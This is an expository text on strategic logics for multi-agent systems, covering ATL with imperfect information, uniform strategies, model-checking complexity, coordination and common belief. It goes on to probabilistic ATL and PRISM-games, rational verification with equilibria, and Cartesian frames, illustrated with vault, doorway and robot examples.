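The ATL algorithm under full information assumes that every agent sees the whole state before acting, so it can find a guarantee that the agent cannot use. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, shows this with an example by Pierre-Yves Schobbens. A guard sets the code of a vault to 0 or 1, and later a robber who hasn't seen the code types one digit.

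| | Robber types 0 | Robber types 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is 0** | the vault opens | alarm |
| **Code is 1** | alarm | the vault opens |

Each code has a digit that opens the vault, but no single digit works for both codes. In ATL the formula ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩ eventually (the vault is open) is still true before the guard sets the code, because a strategy may assign 0 to one state and 1 to the other.

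### Knowing that one can and knowing how

In 2002 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge extended ATL to cover knowledge. The models of their logic, *alternating-time temporal epistemic logic* (ATEL), also specify which states each agent can't tell apart. Observation functions in learning models specify this too, since an agent can't tell apart states that give it the same observation. The formula K_a φ, read "a knows that φ", is true at a state if φ is true at every state that a can't tell apart from it.

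The new operator lets goals be about knowledge. In Jamroga's example of an election, a voter must not be able to prove to a blackmailer how they voted, even by cooperating. The requirement, for every candidate c, is not ⟨⟨voter, blackmailer⟩⟩ eventually K_blackmailer (the voter chose c).

ATEL, however, keeps ATL's definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, under which the robber can still guarantee that the vault opens. Putting K_robber in front of the formula doesn't help, because the formula is true at every state the robber considers possible before the alarm sounds. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, trace this fault to combining knowledge and strategies as if they were independent.

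Most later logics repair this by allowing only *uniform strategies*, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. If the agent remembers the past, the situations are sequences of states. Two sequences look the same to the agent if they have the same length and it can't tell apart the states at any given position. The robber's uniform strategies must prescribe the same digit for both codes, so none of them guarantees success from the start.

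Uniformity alone is not enough. Suppose the guard has set the code to 0. "Type 0 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the vault. If that were sufficient, as Jamroga and Ågotnes point out, the robber would lack the ability at first and acquire it by waiting for the guard to set a code that the robber can't see. The definition must also cover the other states that the agent considers possible, and the order of the words matters again:

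- An agent *knows that* it can reach a goal if, for every state it considers possible, some uniform strategy reaches the goal from there.
- An agent *knows how* to reach a goal if some uniform strategy reaches the goal from every state it considers possible.

Once the code is set, the robber knows that it can open the vault but doesn't know how. Goranko (2024) stresses in a course on logics for multi-agent systems that only knowing how gives practical ability. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished the two kinds of knowledge long before logicians formalised the distinction.

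An agent can know how to do something without knowing the current state. In *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009) describe Ann, who is blind and can't tell whether the light in her room is on. If the light has a button that turns it on for a while and never turns it off, Ann knows how to make sure the light is on, because pressing the button works whether it was on or off. If the light has a switch that reverses its state, she knows that either flipping the switch or leaving it alone would work, but not which.

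Broersen and colleagues also criticise the condition in the ATEL-based repairs that an agent must have the same available actions in states it can't tell apart. If flipping the switch is called "put the light on" when the light is off and "put the light off" when it is on, the condition implies that Ann can tell the two states apart. Their own logic, which adds knowledge to stit, doesn't depend on what actions are called. A designer who keeps the ATEL-based models can avoid the problem by naming actions after the commands an agent sends, such as "flip", not their effects.

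### Finding out and remembering

An agent may be able to find out what it needs to know. In another of Jamroga's examples, a man at a shooting gallery wants to hit a rubber duck that is in one of two cells. He can shoot left, shoot right or look. Looking shows him the duck for one step, after which he is back where he started. If he remembers what he saw, he knows how to hit the duck. He looks first, then shoots at the cell where he saw it.

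A man without memory doesn't know how to hit the duck. He has to do the same thing every time he is back at the start, so he either looks forever or shoots blindly. But he can look, and while he sees the duck on the left, say, he knows a strategy that will hit it, which is to shoot left from then on. So he can reach a state in which he knows how to hit the duck, even though he doesn't know how at the start. He can't combine the two plans into one strategy, because one has him look at the start and the other has him shoot there.

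Partial observation breaks the ATL algorithm, which adds a state to its collection whenever the coalition can force a move into the states collected so far. That step is always sound with full information. Under partial observation, an agent's action in one state also fixes its action in every state that looks the same to it, so the algorithm can't check each state separately.

### What checking costs in the four cases

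Schobbens distinguished four versions of ATL by whether agents see the whole state and whether they remember the past. Jamroga lists the computational complexity of checking each version on models written out in full. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by a program that may call a solver for NP problems.

| Formulas | Full observation, no memory | Full observation, memory | Partial observation, no memory | Partial observation, memory |
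|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, coalitions of one or two | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| One step, larger coalitions | polynomial | polynomial | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ |
| ATL | polynomial | polynomial | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

When agents have no memory, a program can check any one uniform strategy quickly by deleting the transitions that the strategy rules out, but there can be very many strategies to check. For example, two agents with two actions each have 4 joint actions per state. With 20 states and full observation, the program has only 80 entries in the transition table to examine, but the agents have up to 2⁴⁰ joint strategies, more than a trillion.

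Schobbens proved that no efficient method can decide in general whether an agent has a winning uniform strategy, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently. His proof uses a one-agent game based on a logical formula with clauses such as "x or not y". For each clause, the agent sees the name of one variable at a time and declares it true or false. It moves to the next clause once a declaration satisfies the current one, and loses if none does. The agent cannot distinguish states that show the same variable, so a uniform strategy gives each variable one value throughout the game. The agent can therefore guarantee a win exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard NP-complete problem.

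For a single step, the difficulty of the problem depends on the size of the coalition. Every state that two agents must take into account looks like the actual state to at least one of them. Once we fix what both do in the actual state, at most one agent's action is still open in each other state, and a program can work through these states quickly. With three agents, two agents' actions may still be open in the same state, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

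Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents observe only part of the state and remember everything they have observed. Alur and colleagues announced this in 2002, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) supplied a proof. The proof converts any Turing machine into a finite model with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts.

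In this model, runs of the same length stand for the cells of the machine's tape and the boundaries between them, and agent 3's choices decide which run takes place. When the machine's head moves right, agent 1 must announce the move in the cell that the head leaves. Agent 1 can't tell that cell from the boundary next to it, so it makes the same announcement at the boundary. Agent 2 must repeat the announcement there. Because agent 2 can't tell the boundary from the next cell, the next cell receives the machine's new state. Any wrong announcement leads to the error state. An algorithm for this version of ATL would therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

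The proof depends on a coalition of two agents that see different things. For a single agent with memory, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. It is also decidable for coalitions that share everything they observe, because such a coalition behaves like one agent. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) extends the decidable cases to classes such as *hierarchical observation*, in which the agents form a chain and each sees everything that the next one sees. This covers a chain of supervisors who read all their subordinates' messages, but not two agents with separate private messages.

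### Who has to know the plan

With several agents, a definition of "knowing how" must also specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose robot a can type the code but hasn't seen it, and robot b has seen the code but can't type. Jamroga's standard definition requires every member of the group to be sure of the plan, so a and b together can't guarantee that the vault opens. If only one member has to be sure, they can, because b can identify the right plan and a can carry it out.

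The weaker definition covers only what the robots could achieve by talking. A designer who wants the guarantee itself should add a step in which b sends the code to a. The pair then has a uniform strategy, in which b sends the code and a types it, so the guarantee also holds under the strict definition. Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Strategic Logic* can express both definitions, along with others, such as one in which outside consultants work out the group's plan. It evaluates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ at a set of states and requires one uniform strategy that works from all of them.

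The strict definition overturns some laws of coalition logic. Suppose robot a sees that a door isn't jammed and can open it, while b can't see whether it is jammed. Robot a alone can guarantee that the door opens, but the coalition of a and b can't, because b considers it possible that the door is jammed and no plan opens a jammed door. Adding a member can therefore remove a guarantee, and a designer who includes a harmless bystander in a coalition may get a misleading negative result. All agents together can also no longer guarantee everything that can happen. The robber may type the right digit by luck, but the robber and the guard can't guarantee it unless the guard reveals the code.

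### Choosing the same plan

Agents can fail to coordinate even when all of them see the whole state. In the state *neither* at the doorway, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ next (one robot is across) is true, and two joint plans achieve it, "a first" and "b first". If each robot picks one of these plans on its own, two of the four combinations fail:

| | b picks "a first" and stays | b picks "b first" and goes |
|---|---|---|
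| **a picks "a first" and goes** | only a | neither |
| **a picks "b first" and stays** | neither | only b |

The operator expresses that a successful joint plan exists, but does not specify how the members come to follow the same one. This is not a problem if a designer takes a plan from the model checker and installs each robot's part of it. But agents that choose their own plans may keep failing even when the formula is true.

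This gap in the semantics of ATL led Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm to study which joint goals agents can reach by reasoning alone, in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017). In one example, three robbers have scattered and must each decide whether to enter a bakery by the front door or the basement. Casper has the crowbar they need for the front door, Jonathan has the lantern they need for the basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need for either. Casper never does worse by going to the front door, and Jonathan never does worse by going to the basement. If both act on this, the robbery succeeds whichever way Jesper goes.

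Like avoiding passive responsibility, this kind of reasoning doesn't tell the robots at the doorway who should go first, but an agreement or convention does. For instance, the robots could agree always to use the successful joint action that comes first alphabetically, which is "a goes, b stays" if a's action is listed first. Jamroga describes the same remedy for longer plans, in which the agents rank all joint strategies in advance and always use the highest-ranked one that works. This succeeds only if they agree on which strategies work, so what they know about the state must be common to them all.

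If the agents have no names or agreed order, the doorway is the hardest coordination problem with two agents and two options. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) analyses games in which two players must pick the same option and see each other's choices after every round. Two people who keep sidestepping the same way on a pavement are playing the two-option version. No rule that treats both players alike and both options alike guarantees that they will succeed, however many rounds they play. The best such rule is to choose at random each time, and players who follow it succeed in two rounds on average.

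A third option makes the task easier. If the players pick different options in the first round, they can both pick the remaining one in the second, so they always succeed within two rounds. At the doorway, the robots can't use a failed step to work out what to do next in this way.

Talking can also solve the problem, although more of it isn't always better. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) studies games in which players share resources, and divides the players into groups that can talk only among themselves. It reports that this can lead to better results for the players as a whole than either silence or a conversation among all of them.

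### Which shared beliefs joint action needs

If a goes only when it is sure that b will stay, it may also have to be sure that b expects a to go. Repeating this reasoning leads to *common belief*, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Many theories of teamwork treat common belief as necessary for acting together, but it is hard to achieve over an unreliable channel. If a sends "I'll go first", it doesn't know whether the message arrived. Robot b can confirm, but then b doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and the sender of every further message has the same problem.

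*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) argues that joint behaviour doesn't always need common belief. In its example, General Y finds an enemy camp too strong to attack alone. She lays traps to block the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier behind to inform General Z, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps, attacks and wins. The generals defeated the enemy together without ever having common belief in their plan, because Z didn't know of the camp before noon and Y believed from 11:30 that Z would never come.

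The generals did have *action-stamped common belief*. A group has this when each member, whenever it acts for the group, believes φ, believes that every member believes φ whenever that member acts, and so on. Y held the required beliefs when she laid the traps and Z held them when he attacked, so the condition is met whatever Y believed in between.

Friedenberg and Halpern prove that action-stamped common belief is exactly the belief needed if members act only when they believe that everyone will do their part. Let φ be "everyone does their part when they should", and suppose that, throughout the model, anyone who acts for the group believes φ. Then "everyone believes φ whenever they act" is true in every possible situation, so anyone who acts believes that as well. Repeating the argument gives the further levels. The converse holds because believing φ when acting is the first level of action-stamped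 common belief.

The proof works for any statement φ, so the argument depends mainly on the premise that members act only if they are sure of one another. Robots that toss coins at the doorway get through without meeting this condition. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that looser kinds of cooperation need less.

The result matters most for machines that decide whether to continue with a joint task. In another of their examples, rescuers prop up a collapsed building so that a robot can remove the roof. They expect the robot within two or three hours, but it arrives after eight. A robot that requires common belief would give up because the rescuers may have lost hope by then, and everyone would wait a week for heavier machinery. A robot that requires only action-stamped common belief would start work.

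When all the parts of a joint action happen in the same step, action-stamped common belief is the same as ordinary common belief, so the weaker notion doesn't help in the doorway case. If the task allows it, a designer can spread the parts over time. For example, an agent that tests a file after another agent has written it needs the right beliefs only when the test starts. If the parts must happen at the same time, a convention built into the agents in advance is safer than last-minute messages.

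### Agents with limited context and private messages

An agent that reads only its own messages observes only part of the state. If its context, the record it can consult when choosing an action, has a fixed maximum length, it also lacks the unlimited memory that makes model checking undecidable. The case that fits such agents is partial observation without memory, with each agent's context included in the state. An agent then cannot distinguish two states in which its context is the same. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, also call this case arguably the most appropriate one for multi-agent systems in general.

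Including the agents' contexts in the state makes checking possible in principle, but the number of states grows quickly. If an agent keeps its last six messages and each can be one of ten, it has a million possible contexts, and two such agents have a trillion combinations. Designers therefore have to reduce messages to the few distinctions that matter for the goal. Notes that an agent saves outside its context also belong in the state, and reading them back is an action that takes a step, like looking for the duck.

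Underestimating the memory of agents that have to reach a goal is safe, because an agent with more memory can still follow the simpler strategy. Overestimating it is unsafe, because a plan may depend on something that is no longer in the agent's context.

A guarantee requires no such assumptions about opponents, because it must hold whatever they do, including when they make a lucky guess. Even with a code of 20 binary digits, which Jamroga considers realistic, the guard can't guarantee that the vault stays shut, although a single guess has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

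## Allowing for chance and for agents' own goals

In ATL, an opponent's one-in-a-million lucky guess rules out a guarantee just as a likely event does. A logic needs probabilities to distinguish the two. Probabilities also let agents choose at random, which can achieve some goals that no fixed rule can.

### Tossing a coin at the doorway

Strategies in ATL are *deterministic*, meaning that the past determines the agent's next action. A *randomised strategy* fixes only the probability of each action. Suppose robot a goes with probability 1/2 in every step while both robots are in the left room, and always goes once b has crossed. Robot b knows this rule but doesn't see a's choice in each step until it has chosen its own action.

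Let x be the lowest probability of crossing that b can hold a to. If b stays, a crosses with probability 1/2, and otherwise the robots are back where they started. If b goes, then a stays with probability 1/2, which lets b cross and leaves the doorway free for a. Otherwise they block each other and start again. Both cases give the same equation:

x = ½ · 1 + ½ · x = (1 + x)/2

The only solution is x = 1, so a crosses with probability 1 whatever b does. The probability that the standoff has ended is at least 1/2 after one step, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. If b crossed first, a needs one more step to cross. The coin could match b's choices forever, but this has probability 0.

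The coin helps only because the robots choose simultaneously. As de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) explain in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, a deterministic strategy bases each move on a history the opponent can also see, so the opponent can prepare an answer to it. In turn-based games, randomising doesn't help an agent reach a goal with probability 1. The coin must also be unpredictable, because if b can reproduce a's random-number generator, it can copy a's choices and block a forever.

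### Goals that an agent can only approach

De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which a player can reach a goal.

| Degree | Meaning | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| sure | one strategy always reaches the goal | at most as many steps as there are states |
| almost sure | one strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 | limited on average |
| limit-sure | for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε | no limit, even on average |

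Robot a is almost sure of getting across. The game hide-or-run illustrates a goal that is only limit-sure. A player hides behind a hill from an opponent who has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs home, and the opponent waits or throws. If the player runs while the opponent throws, the player gets hit and loses. If the opponent throws while the player hides, the player can then run home safely.

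If the player runs with probability p in each round, the opponent can hit the player only by throwing in the same round that the player runs, which succeeds with probability at most p. With p = 0.01, the player gets home with probability at least 0.99, but needs 100 rounds on average if the opponent keeps waiting. The *value* of a game is the highest probability that the player's strategies can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Here it is 1, but no strategy attains it, because a player who never runs doesn't get home if the opponent never throws, and a player who has some chance of running in a given round may be hit if the opponent throws in that round.

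A strategy that guarantees a result close to a game's value may need extremely small probabilities. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen constructed a game with n positions and two actions for each player in every position. For ε below 1/2, any memoryless strategy within ε of this game's value must use some probability smaller than (ε²/(1 − ε)) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻². With ten positions and ε = 0.1, that probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. A game can therefore have a value of 1 that no machine will achieve in practice.

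### Teams that toss separate coins

When a coalition randomises, it matters whether its members can share a coin toss. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must move an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right while an opponent opens one side. The robots succeed if both push towards the open side, try again if both push towards the closed side, and break the object if they push in different directions.

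With a shared coin that the opponent can't see, the robots always push the same way. They succeed with probability 1/2 in each step, and so eventually with probability 1. With two separate fair coins, in each step they succeed with probability 1/4, try again with probability 1/4 and break the object with probability 1/2. They therefore eventually succeed with probability 1/3. No other pair of independent strategies does better against an opponent that knows them.

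Separate coins are sometimes almost as good as a shared one. In an example from *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), two robots must get through a guarded door, and the guard can watch only one of them in each step. A robot that the guard catches can try again, but both robots break if they go through together. If each robot goes with a small probability ε in each step, the unwatched robot goes through alone with probability ε(1 − ε), and both break with probability ε². The robots therefore eventually succeed with probability 1 − ε.

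The difference matters because the usual probabilistic versions of ATL, and the tools that check them, treat a coalition as a single player. For the sliding door, such a tool reports that the robots can succeed with probability 1 even if they have no shared coin. A designer can make this true by giving both robots the same secret list of random numbers in advance. Otherwise the designer needs a logic such as *Individually Randomised ATL*, which Brice and colleagues introduced to distinguish shared from separate coins. Deciding whether a team with separate coins can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete, even for two agents and one opponent, but it can be done in polynomial time if the team shares a coin.

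### Probabilistic ATL

*Probabilistic ATL* adds a probability threshold to each claim about what a coalition can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥q(ψ) means that A has a strategy, possibly randomised, that makes ψ true with probability at least q whatever the other agents do. In the state *neither*, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩P≥1(eventually a is across) is true, although the ATL formula without the threshold is false.

The reward version, *rPATL*, can also express limits on averages, such as the average time or energy a task takes. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended it from turn-based games to *concurrent stochastic games*, which are Markov games with labels on the states. One example in the paper is the claim that a robot can keep its average number of crashes before reaching its goal to at most 1.5, whatever another robot does. If a run never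 reaches the goal, its total counts as infinite.

Their algorithm is part of the model checker PRISM-games. Like the ATL algorithm, it works backwards from the goal, but it stores a number for each state instead of yes or no. In each round it solves a small game at every state. In the doorway example, let v be the current estimate of a's chance of success at *neither*. We can count *only b* as a success because a can then cross freely.

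| | b stays | b goes |
|---|---|---|
| **a goes** | 1 | v |
| **a stays** | v | 1 |

The algorithm finds the probability p of going that gives a the highest average against b's better column. It does this by solving a linear programming problem that maximises u, subject to both p + (1 − p)v and pv + (1 − p) being at least u. The answer is p = 1/2 and u = (1 + v)/2. Starting from v = 0, the rounds give 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

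To find how quickly a can get across, let t be the average number of steps that a needs from *neither*. The table then contains steps, which a wants to keep low:

| | b stays | b goes |
|---|---|---|
| **a goes** | 1 | 1 + t |
| **a stays** | 1 + t | 2 |

The solution is t = (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, and a should go with probability about 0.38. A fair coin is slower in the worst case, because a then needs three steps on average if b always goes and two if b always stays. Going a little less often makes the two averages equal.

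For goals with a fixed number of steps, the results are exact. For goals without a step limit, PRISM-games stops when its estimates hardly change between rounds, which doesn't guarantee that they are close to the true values. In hide-or-run, this method alone would give 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so after 1,000 rounds the change is only about one in a million but the error is still about one in a thousand. PRISM-games avoids this problem in hide-or-run because it first uses graph algorithms to find the states with value 0 or 1, but it remains for values in between.

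### Results from larger models

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested PRISM-games on models from robotics, finance and computer networks. For four of these models, the table shows the largest version with reported worst-case results. These results assume that the other agents try to make the outcome as bad as possible.

| Model | Question | States | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| two robots on a 24 × 24 grid | how quickly can one robot reach its goal? | 330,626 | 13 min |
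| two investors and a market over 48 months | how much profit can one investor make? | 1,972,773 | 53 min |
| a user and three service providers | how much can the user get without paying? | 714,849 | 1 h 53 min |
| three senders on a shared channel | how quickly can two of them send their packets? | 3,334,681 | 1 h 9 min |

Running time depends more on the number of choices than on the number of agents. In the model with three senders, the coalitions have only one option in most states, so most of the small games are trivial. When the players have more than one option in almost every state, PRISM-games can handle up to hundreds of thousands of states within two hours.

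Some results changed when players chose simultaneously instead of taking turns. In a three-month version of the market model with turns, an investor can ensure an average profit of 3.75 by investing immediately. With simultaneous choices, the investor can ensure about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability about 0.49 and otherwise waiting. A rival who wants to lower this profit by cashing in during the same month can no longer be sure of the timing.

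The service providers share information about which users have failed to pay. In the turn-based model, each request must finish before the next one starts. When requests are simultaneous, the providers can't warn one another in time, so a user can obtain more without paying. The turn-based model alone would therefore have led a designer to underestimate the losses.

Engineers have begun to apply these logics to physical systems. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) models the Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket that carries experiments to an altitude of up to 150 km. The model is based on recorded speeds, angles and positions, and represents the weather by probabilities. The formulas express that the flight control system can keep the rocket within safe bounds with at least a given probability. The purpose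 is to recognise states from which the rocket may land in a prohibited area and shut down the engine in time. Because the controller observes only part of the state, the study uses uniform strategies without memory.

Such results depend on the probabilities in the model. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, consider it unrealistic in many settings to know these probabilities exactly. In one version of their models, the designer gives a range for each probability, and the checker assumes the worst case within the ranges. Suppose robot a is alone at the doorway and stalls with probability 0.1 in each step, so that it gets across within two steps with probability 0.99. If the designer knows only that the probability of stalling is between 0.05 and 0.2, the guaranteed probability of getting across in that time falls to 0.96, which would fail a requirement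 of 0.98.

### When the other agents have goals

So far, we have assumed that the other agents do whatever is worst for the coalition. Real agents usually pursue goals of their own, which may not conflict with the coalition's. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) gives a practical reason for taking these goals into account. A system may combine ordinary programs, autonomous robots and human users, and it can be impossible to model how each of them behaves, but it may be easier to state what they want.

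*Rational verification* checks what happens if every agent pursues its goal sensibly. The usual standard is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2022) call rational verification the natural counterpart of model checking for systems with several agents. It considers only the runs that an equilibrium can produce, while ordinary model checking considers every run of the system.

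*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents EVE, a tool that takes a model, a goal for each agent and a claim about the system. The goals and the claim are formulas with temporal operators but no coalition operators, so each is true or false of a single run. EVE can check whether an equilibrium exists, and whether the claim is true in some equilibrium or in every one.

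The three checks can give different answers even in the doorway example. Suppose the robots use deterministic strategies and the claim is that one of them eventually gets across.

| Goals | Equilibria | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| each robot wants to get across | both always get across | in every equilibrium |
| each robot wants to be across while the other is not | one gets across, or they block each other forever | in some |
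| a wants to get across, b wants to prevent it | none | no equilibrium to check |

In the first row, neither robot can guarantee its goal, but whatever strategy b uses, a has a strategy that gets a across. A combination of strategies that leaves a behind is therefore not an equilibrium, and the same is true for b.

In the second row, suppose both robots always go. If a stays instead, b gets across first, so a gains nothing by changing its strategy. The same holds for b, so the blocked doorway is an equilibrium.

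In the third row, whatever strategy one robot picks, the other has a reply that defeats it, so one of them always wants to change and there is no equilibrium. The statement "the claim is true in every equilibrium" is then vacuously true, so a designer should always check that an equilibrium exists. If the robots may choose actions at random, this game has an equilibrium in which a crosses with probability 1.

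PRISM-games can also look for equilibria between two coalitions. It considers only *subgame-perfect* equilibria, which remain equilibria from every state the game might reach, and picks one with the best total result. In the grid model, two robots start in opposite corners and must swap places, and obstacles sometimes push them off course. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot can achieve a probability of about 0.91 of reaching its goal without a crash if the other robot tries to stop it. In the best equilibrium, both robots succeed with probability 1.

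The best equilibrium may not be the one that occurs. In another example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds only with probability q. If they only want their messages to get through, there are two best equilibria, in which one user or the other waits and both succeed, but they must still settle who waits, as in the doorway example. If each wants to be among the first to transmit, the best equilibrium is for both to transmit immediately, so each succeeds only with probability q.

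Equilibria take longer to compute. On a 16 × 16 grid, PRISM-games took about 104 seconds to find how quickly one robot can reach its goal against a hostile one, but it took about 55 minutes to find the best equilibrium when both want to arrive quickly.

### Writing an equilibrium as a formula

Strategy Logic can express a Nash equilibrium because it gives strategies names. Let γa and γb be the goals of the two robots. The strategies x and y form an equilibrium if both of these formulas are true:

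- if ∃z (a, z)(b, y) γa, then (a, x)(b, y) γa
- if ∃z (a, x)(b, z) γb, then (a, x)(b, y) γb

The first formula is true when x achieves a's goal against y if some strategy z does. The second formula is the same condition for b. If E(x, y) is their conjunction, the claim that ψ is true in some equilibrium becomes ∃x ∃y (E(x, y) and (a, x)(b, y) ψ), and the claim that ψ is true in every equilibrium becomes ∀x ∀y (if E(x, y), then (a, x)(b, y) ψ). These formulas combine several goals that share the same strategies, so they lie outside the one-goal fragment.

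Many agents care about how much payoff they receive as well as whether they reach a goal. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* requires a coalition to have a single strategy that achieves a temporal goal and keeps long-run average payoffs above given thresholds. Its example is a warehouse in which two robots must choose the same loading bay to move a pallet. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line it serves, and both lines lose 1 point for each delay. Other traffic can block the aisle, but not twice in a row.

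If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, the robots can alternate between the bays. A cycle takes six steps and includes one delivery for each line and two delays. Each line therefore earns 4 − 2 = 2 points in six steps, or 1/3 per step, and no strategy guarantees both lines more. The robots must remember which bay they served last, because a strategy without memory can't ensure that they keep serving both.

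This logic can express part of what rational verification needs. If a proposed plan gives a coalition an average payoff of 1/3, a formula can express that the coalition could guarantee itself more by abandoning the plan. But the designer must write 1/3 into the formula. The logic can't be used to search for a stable plan directly, because the threshold would depend on each candidate plan's payoff. A direct search would require named strategies, as in Strategy Logic, and terms for their payoffs.

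### Three readings of "the system is safe"

Calling a system safe can mean that nothing the other agents do leads to harm, that harm is sufficiently unlikely, or that no harm occurs if the agents pursue their goals sensibly. For robot a at the doorway, suppose "safe" means that a eventually gets across.

| Reading | Is a safe? |
|---|---|
| against every behaviour of b | no |
| with probability at least 0.99, whatever b does | yes, if a tosses coins |
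| in equilibrium, if each robot wants to get across | yes, in every equilibrium |
| in equilibrium, if each wants to be across while the other is not | only in some equilibria |

The worst-case reading is often too pessimistic. A vault fails the check because a thief might guess all 20 digits, and a plan that assumes hostility can leave cooperative agents worse off, as the robots on the grid show. The worst-case reading can also be too optimistic, because "every behaviour" includes only the actions in the model. If b can pull a back into the left room but the designer has left this action out, the check doesn't cover it.

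The probabilistic reading is misleading when the probabilities are wrong or when an adversary's choices are modelled as chance. An attacker who learns from failed attempts doesn't guess at random, so the frequency of past break-ins is a poor estimate of the probability of another. A small probability of failure per step can also become large over many steps. If the probability of failure is one in a million per one-second step, the probability of at least one failure within a million steps, or less than twelve days, is about 63%.

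Claims about equilibria depend most on assumptions about the agents. They can fail if an agent has a different goal from the one in the model, makes mistakes or breaks down. They can also fail if two agents change their strategies together, because a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. A claim about the best equilibrium is weaker still, since the agents may settle on another one.

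If the agents are strangers or the harm would be severe, a designer should therefore require the worst-case guarantee, and use probabilities only for things that really are random, such as faults and the agents' own coin flips. Equilibria are more useful for agents with known goals, but the designer should check what happens when one agent fails. For example, if each robot wants to get across, it is an equilibrium for a to go first and for b to wait until a is across. But if a breaks down in the left room, b waits forever. If b instead goes after three steps without a crossing, it does just as well when a works and still gets across when a doesn't.

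## Deciding what counts as one agent

Blocking each other forever is an equilibrium when each robot wants to be across while the other is not, because neither robot gains by changing its strategy alone. If one program controlled both robots with the goal of getting either one across, the same behaviour would be a mistake, since the program could change both strategies at once. So the result of the check depends on whether the robots count as two agents or one. Every formalism so far takes the list of agents as given. ATL can combine listed agents into coalitions, but it can't split an agent into parts.

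The theory of *Cartesian frames* starts from a set of possible worlds rather than such a list, and the modeller can divide whatever produces those worlds into an agent and an environment in many ways. Garrabrant (2020) introduced the theory in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented it in a paper, *Cartesian Frames*. Mathematicians had already studied the same objects as *Chu spaces*.

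### Three frames for the doorway

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of:

- a set of options, from which the agent chooses one;
- a set of possible environments, each of which settles everything that the agent's choice leaves open;
- a function that gives one world in W, written x · e, for every option x and every environment e.

A world can be a next state or a whole run. For one step from *neither*, we take the worlds to be the three possible next states. We can then write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

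| Frame for a | b stays | b goes |
|---|---|---|
| **a goes** | only a | neither |
| **a stays** | neither | only b |

| Frame for b | a stays | a goes |
|---|---|---|
| **b goes** | only b | neither |
| **b stays** | neither | only a |

| Frame for the pair | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **a goes, b stays** | only a |
| **a stays, b goes** | only b |
| **both go** | neither |
| **both stay** | neither |

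The pair's frame has one environment because the two actions together determine the result. Its last two rows are the same, and Garrabrant counts frames as equivalent if they differ only in repeated rows or columns, so the pair in effect has three options.

Frames assume independence and determinism, because the function gives exactly one world for every combination of option and environment. If a and b cannot both go through the doorway, no frame can have a's actions as its rows and b's as its columns. If a result depends on chance, chance becomes part of the environment.

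### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which a is across.

- The agent can *ensure* S if it has an option x such that x · e is in S for every environment e.
- It can *prevent* S if it has an option x such that x · e is outside S for every environment e.
- It can *control* S if it can do both.

The first definition has the same form as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ. The options are coalition A's joint actions, the environments are everyone else's joint actions, and S is the set of states where φ is true. The sets that an agent can ensure therefore make up its effectivity function. For a goal that takes many steps, the options are strategies and the worlds are runs.

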